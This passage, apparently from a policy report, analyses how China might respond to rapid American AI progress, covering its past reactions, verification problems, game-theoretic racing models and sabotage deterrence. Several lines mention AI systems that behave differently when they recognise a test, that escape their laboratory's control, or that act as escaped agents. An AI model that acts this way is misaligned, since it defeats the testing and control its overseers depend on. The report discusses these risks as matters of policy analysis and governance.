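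Even through a perfect channel, Beijing would learn little about an American acceleration. If automated research doubled the speed of progress at an American company, there would be no escape or attack to report. American officials would see the speedup as a success to keep secret, and they would have no duty to tell Beijing.

### What limits on development would need

An agreement to limit development would first have to define what it forbids. The Beijing red line on self-improvement is one candidate, but negotiators would need to turn "human approval and assistance" into something an inspector could check, such as a maximum number of chips running AI agents on AI research. Each country would then have to declare its large data centres and laboratories, and the parties would need a way to detect undeclared ones.

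Inspections would have to be frequent, because a developer with enough chips could start and finish a large training run between two quarterly visits. Continuous records from the chips would work better, but each side would have to trust the other's monitoring hardware inside its own most valuable laboratories. Both governments would also need the legal power to stop a company, and a rule for what happens when one side breaks the agreement. Since the United States is ahead, any joint freeze would leave China behind, which gives Beijing a reason to refuse.

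Nothing in the September agreement or the accounts from Shenzhen addresses these problems. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate. He preferred to start with standards and guidelines. Sheehan hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. According to China Daily, he suggested that technical experts compare notes on how to test for loss of control, how to build isolated environments that can contain a model, and how to examine systems that behave differently when they recognise a test.

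Such exchanges would be worthwhile and would help prepare for verification, but even that preparation would take time. The first American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons lasted two and a half years, even though satellites could count missile silos. Satellites cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### When Beijing breaks off talks

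Chinese leaders have often suspended talks on one subject to protest about another. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and several other matters. The high-level military talks did not resume until after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control, which had barely begun, because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

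Wang Yi, the foreign minister, had explained the reasoning to the American climate envoy in 2021. He said the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. Beijing also believes that Washington wants safety talks more than China does, so China can apply pressure by withholding them while giving up little. Some Chinese strategists suspect that crisis hotlines mainly benefit the United States, whose ships and aircraft could operate closer to China if Washington were confident that any accident could be contained.

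Washington sometimes does the same. In 2023 it postponed its secretary of state's visit to Beijing because of the balloon. But China has done this to safety talks in particular, including talks it stood to gain from.

Taiwan could easily cause another interruption. In September the White House was still reviewing an arms package for the island worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), which expected Beijing to press for further delay. If Trump approved the package, Beijing could naturally respond by suspending the AI dialogue. The new chip rule could also cause an interruption. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the rule as a test of the détente, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes the summit left open.

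Some evidence supports the opposite view. China suspended the arms control talks in July 2024 but still agreed to the nuclear statement in Lima four months later, which shows that Xi can make an exception. In November 2026 he met Trump three days after the new chip restrictions and let the AI agreement stand. The trade truce gave him a good reason to. He and Trump were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts still to settle.

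Faster American AI development would test this patience much more severely. Washington would probably tighten chip controls to protect its lead, and Chinese officials would look for ways to retaliate just when they most needed to know what was happening inside American laboratories. Because trade negotiators now run the AI talks, a new fight over chips or tariffs could end them even if both governments still thought AI safety mattered.

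## How Beijing has reacted to earlier American advances

No past event closely resembles an intelligence explosion, but since 2016 Beijing has responded to several American advances in AI and to American limits on chips. Each time, it tried to strengthen China's technology. It often regulated AI as well, but it placed much tighter limits on what the public could use or foreigners could obtain than on what laboratories could build. Chinese leaders have also restrained technologies and industries they valued, usually after a scandal or accident at home.

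| Date | American event | Beijing's main response within a year | Accelerated or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 and May 2017 | AlphaGo's victories at Go | National AI plan | Accelerated |
| October and November 2022 | Chip controls, then ChatGPT | Support for large models and domestic chips; rules for chatbots | Both |
| April to December 2025 | Disputes over Nvidia's chips for China | Pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips | Accelerated chip-making, at some cost to AI |
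| April 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos | Calls for Chinese equivalents; draft export controls | Both so far |
| September 2026 | Debate on slowing AI | Rejection of the American proposal; new safety guidance | Regulated slightly |

The last two events are less than a year old, so their entries are provisional.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to nil in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Chinese websites dropped live video of the match, reportedly on official orders. Less than two months later, the State Council published its national AI plan.

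The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Washington in 1957. The comparison exaggerates AlphaGo's effect on policy. Before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017, four Chinese agencies had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, the Chinese Academy of Engineering was promoting a programme called AI 2.0, and officials had studied the AI strategy that the Obama White House published in October 2016. Ke's defeat came too late to have prompted China's 2017 AI plan, though Lee Sedol's earlier loss to AlphaGo may have made leaders more willing to approve it.

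Beijing clearly accelerated its AI development after AlphaGo, and it didn't introduce most of its AI laws until the 2020s. But a program that played Go gave the leadership little to fear, so this response is almost no evidence of how it weighs danger against speed.

### Chip controls and ChatGPT

On 7 October 2022 Washington restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls the two events "dual shocks" for Chinese developers. According to DigiChina's summary of the paper, Chinese commentators asked why breakthroughs like ChatGPT weren't happening in China, five years after the national plan.

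Beijing responded to the chip controls mostly by retaliating and supporting Chinese suppliers. In December 2022 it complained to the World Trade Organization. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, and that July it announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips.

Beijing's response to ChatGPT was more mixed. The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, the draft required all training data sources to comply with information controls and reflect "core socialist values". Early Chinese models relied on foreign open-source models trained partly on websites that China censors, so complying would have set Chinese companies back by months.

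Seventeen days after the draft appeared, the Politburo called for attention to developing AGI, building an environment for innovation and preventing risks. The final rules, published in July, were much easier on companies. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, but the final rules required only effective steps to improve it. The regulators also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining models that produced forbidden content, removed the draft's specific fines, and exempted research and internal use. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other agencies, including the economic planner and the ministries for science and industry, also signed the final rules.

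Fear of falling behind probably contributed to the softening in 2023, but ordinary lobbying by companies and industry ministries may explain much of it. Chinese regulators also soften drafts when there is no foreign shock. In April 2026 they issued final rules on AI companions, four months after the draft. Concordia AI found that they had narrowed the scope from all "human-like" AI to services offering continuous emotional interaction. It also found that they had replaced a duty to have a person take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user is suicidal, with a looser duty to intervene. Officials strengthened only the protections for children.

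The final rules still delayed Chinese products. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, nine months after ChatGPT's release. Although China was behind, Beijing held back public chatbots until it was satisfied that it could control what they said. Companies could keep training better models while they waited.

Concern about more extreme dangers grew in the same period. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that the way Chinese researchers and officials discussed AI safety had changed significantly over the previous two years, and that evidence was mounting that they shared Western scientists' worries about catastrophic risk. An American advance can therefore make Chinese officials worry more about AI and also want more of it.

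### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to be weak enough to sell in China under American rules. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for those sales, and in July it agreed to let them resume. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but on 31 July China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in them. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September they reportedly told the largest ones to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. When President Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in December, Beijing was slow to approve purchases.

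Chinese officials had several motives for limiting purchases of American chips. Some American legislators wanted chips to report their location, which gave Beijing grounds for suspicion. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also said America wanted to sell China chips good enough to get its developers "addicted". Limiting purchases also created demand for Huawei's chips and gave China something to bargain with in the trade talks.

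After the Politburo's April session, Sinocism had predicted that China and the United States would build separate AI systems however much Washington relaxed its controls. Beijing's actions that summer supported the prediction. It turned away computing power that its developers could have used, even though American companies were well ahead in both chips and models.

Beijing's decision to turn away Nvidia's H20 chips is the best evidence that it will accept slower AI progress while it is behind, though its aim was independence, not safety. Beijing also gave up less than it seems, because the H20 was poor for training, and Chinese companies had stockpiles and could still rent better chips abroad. The American rule of November 2026 threatens those rentals, so turning away Nvidia's chips would now slow China's AI progress more.

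### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and instead gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their systems first. No Chinese company took part in this programme, Project Glasswing.

Few Chinese commentators dismissed Mythos as hype. In the reactions translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC said that American companies could use Mythos to improve their defences quickly, which would widen their lead in security. They added that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies relied on many of the same programs in which Mythos had found flaws, but would have to find and repair those flaws without its help.

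Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, warned that if American laboratories stopped selling their best models, the Chinese AI companies trailing them would lose the benefits of distillation and find it harder even to learn how the models worked.

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that China must develop its own equivalent, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. Zhou would profit from more spending on security, but Chinese developers were already trying to build such a model. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, said in June that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. By July Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions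 on advanced AI models* (2026). In August Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) relayed a report that ByteDance was developing a rival.

Beijing may also have tried to get access to Mythos. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access at a private meeting in Singapore, and the company refused. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to the *New York Times* report summarised in Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. That is an American inference, but it fits what anonymous sources said in August. Chinese officials feared that Mythos could become an offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. *China is quietly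 anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this private worry with China's year-long public campaign for open AI.

Public statements were milder at first. In June, Li (2026), who works at a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, warned in *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives* that the breakthrough could intensify competition between countries and said that China could play a constructive role. ChinaTalk notes that Zhou Haibing, a vice-minister at the economic planning agency, told reporters the same month that China would strengthen prevention and explore cooperation on overseeing AI.

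Chen Yixin, the security minister, was more alarmed in his September essay, where he called Mythos a sign of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyberattacks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using the model against China. Chen expected a new phase of "AI versus AI", in which a country without strong models of its own would be hard to defend. He also criticised foreign export controls and closed-source models.

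### Controls on who can use Chinese models

Beijing also tried to keep Chinese expertise at home. Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

On 12 June the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models. By early July China's commerce ministry was leading talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the talks covered unreleased models. RANE reports that officials also considered making it an offence to leak or steal AI technology and restricting funding for AI start-ups. Beijing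 likely wanted the same ability after seeing Washington control access to dangerous models, according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026).

On 16 October two ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export China would ban or restrict. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules would apply if a company deployed a model overseas that contained restricted technology, but not if foreigners used it through an online interface. Concordia AI concluded that the rules would not end open-weight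 models, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests officials may sort such models into tiers by risk.

None of these measures would stop a Chinese laboratory from building a model as capable as Mythos. Beijing also did not visibly intervene when Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3, both of which anyone could download. In July four ChinaTalk contributors, who all assumed that a Chinese company would build a model equal to Mythos, estimated what would happen once it did. Two thought it most likely that ministries and trusted companies would get the model first, as in Project Glasswing. A third thought this and an ordinary public release equally likely. The fourth thought the model would most likely be kept secret within laboratories and government.

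### The debate on slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, but said democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing American companies' lead over China. President Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way.

The Chinese foreign ministry responded on 14 September by complaining about fear-mongering and vicious competition. State media were blunter. The *Global Times* called the proposal a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang, an expert on America at Fudan University, as saying that AI governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages" or constrain other countries' development. The industry analyst Ma Jihua added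 that the United States would be unable to constrain China's progress.

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) contrasts these replies with the alarm in Chen Yixin's essay, published the same weekend. On 14 September the CAC also released version 3.0 of its non-binding safety framework, which treats loss of control as a core risk. Chinese officials can believe that AI is dangerous and still see no reason to accept a plan that would keep China in second place.

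For the same reason, the episode is a poor test of whether Beijing would ever slow down. A government determined to race would have rejected Amodei's terms, and so would a cautious one that wanted equal treatment. Trump's refusal also meant China had no American slowdown to match. An offer from Washington of equal, verifiable limits would be a much better test, but China has not yet had to respond to such an offer.

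### When Beijing has restrained something it valued

In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and within days the science ministry ordered him to stop. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. A year later the legislature made it a crime to implant edited human embryos, and the law took effect in March 2021.

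No foreign rival was ahead in making edited babies, and American law prevented regulators from approving such trials. Beijing banned a use of gene editing that few other governments would have allowed, but it kept supporting gene therapy and other genetic research, and in 2022 it eased approval of gene-edited crops. The edited-babies case still shows how quickly the Chinese state can stop a project in an emergency, even though the criminal law took two years.

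**Internet platforms.** In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Days later they halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant, which would have been the largest in history. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). Officials then acted against DiDi, private tutoring companies and video games. Officials had worried about monopolies, risky lending and control of data before Ma spoke, and the power of private companies probably worried the Party too.

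American platforms were larger worldwide, but Google and Facebook could not take customers from Chinese companies in China because Beijing blocked their services. The leadership also considered consumer apps less important than chips. Even so, Beijing's campaign against its tech companies hurt firms that paid for much of China's AI research, which shows that Xi will accept heavy losses to assert control. Beijing began to relax the campaign in spring 2022, as the economy weakened, months before ChatGPT appeared. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk thinks Xi learned from the campaign that the state can't be relied on to produce the breakthroughs needed to keep up in AI.

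In March 2025 a Xiaomi electric car crashed on a motorway in Anhui, killing three students. Its driver-assistance system had been steering until seconds before the impact. The next month the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what such systems could do and not to test unfinished software on customers. The ministry let them keep developing self-driving cars, and in December it approved two Chinese models that could drive themselves under limited conditions.

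Foreign competition was a factor in this case, since Tesla had brought its most advanced driver-assistance software to China that February and was arguably ahead. But the ministry's rules also applied to Tesla's cars in China, so they didn't give Tesla an advantage there. Beijing can't impose such rules on models inside an American laboratory.

### How far the pattern can be trusted

In all three cases of restraint, Beijing acted after something had visibly gone wrong or someone had challenged its authority. It limited particular uses or companies and let the underlying research continue. When the United States was ahead in AI, Beijing accepted delays to control what chatbots told the public and to reduce dependence on American chips. It has not publicly held back a frontier model on the grounds that the model might escape control.

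Concern for Party rule could change this. Chen Yixin's September essay listed the threat to political security first among six risks from AI. The 2020 campaign and the 2023 chatbot rules suggest that if the leadership saw a powerful model as a threat to its authority, it might restrain even a leading Chinese company while an American rival was ahead. It would probably start by restricting who could use the model.

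The record is too short to support a confident forecast. Some form of acceleration followed each of the first four American events in the table, but a government that sped up only half the time would still have a one in 16 chance of doing so four times in a row. The cases also aren't independent, because the same leader was in charge throughout and each American restriction on chips strengthened a policy of self-reliance that he already favoured. China's AI industry was also growing quickly for commercial reasons, so some of the acceleration would have happened without the American events.

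An intelligence explosion would be faster and more dangerous than any of these events. After ChatGPT, Beijing had months to draft rules, and Chinese companies had a public product to study. Chinese developers needed only about three months to come close to Mythos in one important skill. If an American company's systems improved greatly within weeks and it released nothing, Chinese officials would have much less time to respond and Chinese companies would have little to copy.

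China's leaders might also lack the kind of event that has made them stop in the past. He Jiankui's experiment and the Xiaomi crash both happened in China, where officials could investigate and assign blame. An American laboratory could lose control of its systems without Beijing seeing any early sign. Lily, another ChinaTalk contributor, points out that everyone with the expertise to brief the leadership on such a model has a stake in the AI race.

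## When a trailing country gains by racing

There is no close historical parallel to an intelligence explosion, but game theorists have modeled when a trailing country gains from racing. In most of their models, it gains if it would find second place intolerable, if its own racing adds little to a danger it already faces, or if it cannot check whether its rival has slowed down. The models show which beliefs would change a decision to race or hold back, but not what China's leaders believe.

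### The security dilemma

Two governments that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that the fleet could only be an offensive weapon.

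AI raises the same difficulty. If Chen Yixin is right that a country without strong models will be hard to defend, China needs such models for its own protection, and Washington will see them as weapons.

Jervis uses two games to explain why cooperation fails. In a stag hunt, everyone does best by catching the stag together, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will leave to chase a rabbit, so distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Trust doesn't solve this problem, because a player who trusts the other has even more to gain by cheating.

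Writers on AI disagree about which game best describes an AI race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, much like the stag hunt. They argue that racing would raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control so much that rational states should prefer to cooperate. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives safety less priority. The countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the risks they perceive. If they fear the risks more, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

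For Jervis, the strongest driver of the security dilemma is a state's fear of what it would lose if it cooperated and its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed their country would still be safe if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Chinese officials could disagree in the same way about an American lead in AI.

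### Cutting corners to catch up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race that later writers still use. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward that rival. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

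Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the trailing team must cut its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, so its chance of success is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It therefore gains by racing only when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to Δ < e × s. A team that is far behind, or doesn't much mind losing, gives up, and the leader can then be careful. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader sets its safety at 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.6.

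The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that can see a rival close behind knows that a little recklessness may decide the race. But when enmity is low and recklessness matters more than skill, the teams can be safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own.

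According to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states that learn about their rivals' capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, but the information can also raise the risk. News of an American breakthrough could therefore discourage Beijing or spur it on, depending on how large the new gap looked.

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state is willing to gamble on unsafe technology when it is fairly close to the leader and the two are highly adversarial. A state that is weak or only moderately hostile avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. China's best models are only months behind, so China is now closer to the position in which a hostile state would gamble.

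### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of anything real. Let first place be worth V, second place F and a disaster D. If China's chance of coming first is w and the chance of disaster is q, an option is worth:

(1 − q)[wV + (1 − w)F] + qD

In this example, V is 100, F is 20, D is −100, and the United States is accelerating. If China races too, it has a 30% chance of coming first, and the chance of disaster is 20%. Racing is worth 0.8 × (30 + 14) − 20, or 15.2. If China holds back alone, its chance of coming first drops to 5%, but the chance of disaster drops only to 15%, because the Americans are still racing. Holding back alone is worth 5.4.

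| China's option | w | q | Value if F = 20 | Value if F = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race against a racing United States | 0.30 | 0.20 | 15.2 | 48.8 |
| Hold back alone | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5.4 | 53.9 |
| Joint restraint | 0.20 | 0.05 | 29.2 | 74.8 |
| Secretly break a joint limit | 0.60 | 0.12 | 47.8 | 69.0 |

When F is 20, China faces a prisoner's dilemma. It does better by racing if the Americans race and by cheating if they keep to a joint limit, even though joint restraint is worth almost twice as much to China as an open race.

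Governments can overlook the option of joint restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both built, and recommended building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

A small change in the numbers turns the game into a stag hunt, in which China would keep a deal if it trusted the United States to do the same. If a secret project had to skip safety tests, cheating might carry a 25% chance of disaster instead of 12%. Cheating would then be worth 26.0, less than the 29.2 from keeping the agreement, but racing would still be better than holding back alone.

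### Whether second place is tolerable

If F, the value of second place, is 80 instead of 20, China does better by holding back even when the Americans race. Holding back becomes the better choice when F reaches about 60. China would usually come second if it held back, so a higher F adds more to the value of holding back than to the value of racing. If F is above about 66, China would have no reason to break a joint limit even if nobody could detect the violation.

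China's leaders may disagree about F. If they consider falling behind an existential threat, as Paul Triolo thinks they probably do, F is low. It is higher for an official who expects most of the gains to come from spreading AI through the economy, which doesn't require the best models.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question for superintelligence. They value a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and assume that a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all contest where a lead in capability usually decides the outcome, their formula implies that a country far behind a racing rival would pause only if it thought losing control was at least about 19 times as bad as a safe win was good. If W is only 0.2, this threshold falls to about 3. If the rival paused as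 well, the threshold would be about 4 even in a winner-takes-all contest.

The two models make different predictions for a country that is far behind. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, it gives up because the country with the higher score always wins. In Roussel and colleagues' model, luck also matters and only the winner's recklessness can cause a catastrophe, so the trailing country loses nothing if an unlikely bid to win fails. In some cases, the leader even pauses out of fear while the trailing country keeps racing. China would therefore not necessarily pause if the United States did.

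Washington can influence how much China stands to lose by coming second. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and a rival that may attack first for fear of losing its sovereignty. The leading state tries to show that it would not exploit its advantage. In the model, its gain from doing so depends partly on the signal it has sent, so a useful signal would reduce what it gains by breaking its promise.

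Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes a more practical bargain, in which the trailing country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. China could also make second place safer without a bargain. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) advises the United States to focus on becoming resilient to whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than on winning or slowing the race. Chinese officials could apply much of that advice to their own networks and armed forces.

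### How much danger racing adds

In the worked example, China's decision to race raises the chance of disaster from 15% to 20%. With F at 20, racing is worthwhile unless it raises that chance to about 27% or more. But if D is −1,000, as it might be for a leader who took *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival seriously, holding back unilaterally is better even when second place is worth only 20.

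But the size of the disaster matters only because China's choice affects its likelihood. If racing raised the probability of disaster by one percentage point instead of five, D would have to be below about −1,650 before holding back alone made sense. If racing added nothing, D would not affect the choice, since China would face the same risk either way. An official who was terrified of losing control of AI could therefore still favour racing if they believed that the danger came from American laboratories and that Chinese restraint would not reduce it.

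*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AGI. When coming second is bad enough, the players no longer benefit from waiting, so they deploy early no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that only the most capable system creates danger. Their model has two firms, though they think the results may also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading system is ahead of that research. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leader can pause to let safety catch up, while the follower races until the two firms are level. In this model, a country that races to catch up may still slow down once it draws level.

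This assumption is reasonable if China mostly repeats what American developers have already done safely. It is less reasonable if Chinese laboratories cut corners to save time, or if their progress makes the Americans go faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. If so, China's racing would add more danger than its laboratories alone could cause.

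### Whether anyone can check a deal

If second place is worth 20, secretly breaking a joint limit is worth 47.8 to China, while keeping it is worth 29.2. If both countries would return to an open race once the Americans caught China cheating, cheating would be worth less than keeping the limit when the chance of detection passed about 57%. Inspectors would not need to be perfect, but they would have to catch cheating before it produced a lasting lead.

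China would have the same worry about the Americans. If it kept to a limit while they cheated, it would be in roughly the same position as if it had held back alone. If China intended to comply, it would gain from signing only if it thought the chance of American compliance was above about 41%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a moratorium would be "toothless" without a way to check compliance.

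Jervis thinks inspections help even when they can't guarantee a rival's future intentions, because they relieve immediate fears and give warning of later trouble. He also suggests breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats once. This would work better in a slow negotiation than during a sudden acceleration, when a single step might decide the outcome.

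In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance their technology until they stop for good, and the risk of disaster grows with the more advanced firm's technology. The outcome depends heavily on how quickly each firm detects that the other has stopped. If detection is immediate, both stop by a definite point. If it is slow, a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time, and both may race until disaster strikes.

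The firms may also doubt that their rival is rational. They always race to disaster when trust is very low, but two rational firms rarely do when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible. Somewhat faster detection can then make the outcome worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but even faster detection removes this problem.

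When countries can respond to each other, information lets each reward the other's restraint. Beijing would therefore gain more from proof that the Americans had stopped training than from an accurate ranking of their models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards, so learning that a rival is close only makes them compete harder.

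Unreleased models make that proof harder to get. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before others react.

### Sabotage instead of racing

A country that could neither catch up nor accept second place might try to stop the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. No state would make the attempt because each would expect this response.

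A rival would have reason to sabotage the project because the leader could dominate everyone else if it kept control of a superintelligence, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. But sabotage has to work before the project succeeds, whereas a nuclear power can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts that states would act if a rival raced ahead, but doubts that the threat of sabotage would be a stable deterrent. It finds no clear red line that rivals could monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a determined country's progress. Because the stakes and the uncertainty are so high, leaders might also change their minds quickly about whether to attack. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on the difficulty of telling how close a rival is to superintelligence.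 *Against racing to AGI* adds that sabotage could escalate into war, might only delay a project, and would deter less once countries had hardened their data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage in any case, and that the right measures could turn those threats into stable deterrence. This is a good argument for preparing for sabotage, but it doesn't show that Chinese intelligence would notice an acceleration inside an American company in time, or that a cyberattack would delay the company by more than a few weeks.

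A policy of sabotage would also make accidents more dangerous. Officials who already expected sabotage would be quicker to retaliate for damage done by an escaped AI agent, unless a warning through the incident channel stopped them.

### What the example leaves out

The worked example treats China as a single decision-maker with settled preferences. In practice, an official might lose his job if China fell behind but get no credit for helping to avoid a disaster. Xi might judge second place mainly by whether American AI could weaken the Party's hold on power. Company executives and provincial leaders would press for their own interests, and the advice that reached the Politburo would reflect those interests.

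The example also leaves out theft. If Chinese spies could steal an advanced American model, China could hold back its own research and still come a close second, or even first. American companies would respond with tighter security, which would make it harder for the two countries to check on each other.

Distillation, which lets Chinese developers copy released American models, has also made coming second less harmful to China so far than a winner-takes-all view implies. Second place might become much less tolerable if American companies stopped releasing their best models.

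The example also leaves out a possible conflict over Taiwan or chips. If China raced openly, Washington might tighten its export controls again and reduce China's chance of coming first. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the United States depends on them more than China does because American controls already deny Chinese companies many of the best ones. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race might therefore see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow the United States down, at the risk of a war that could be disastrous even if AI remained under control.

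## Four readings of China's intentions

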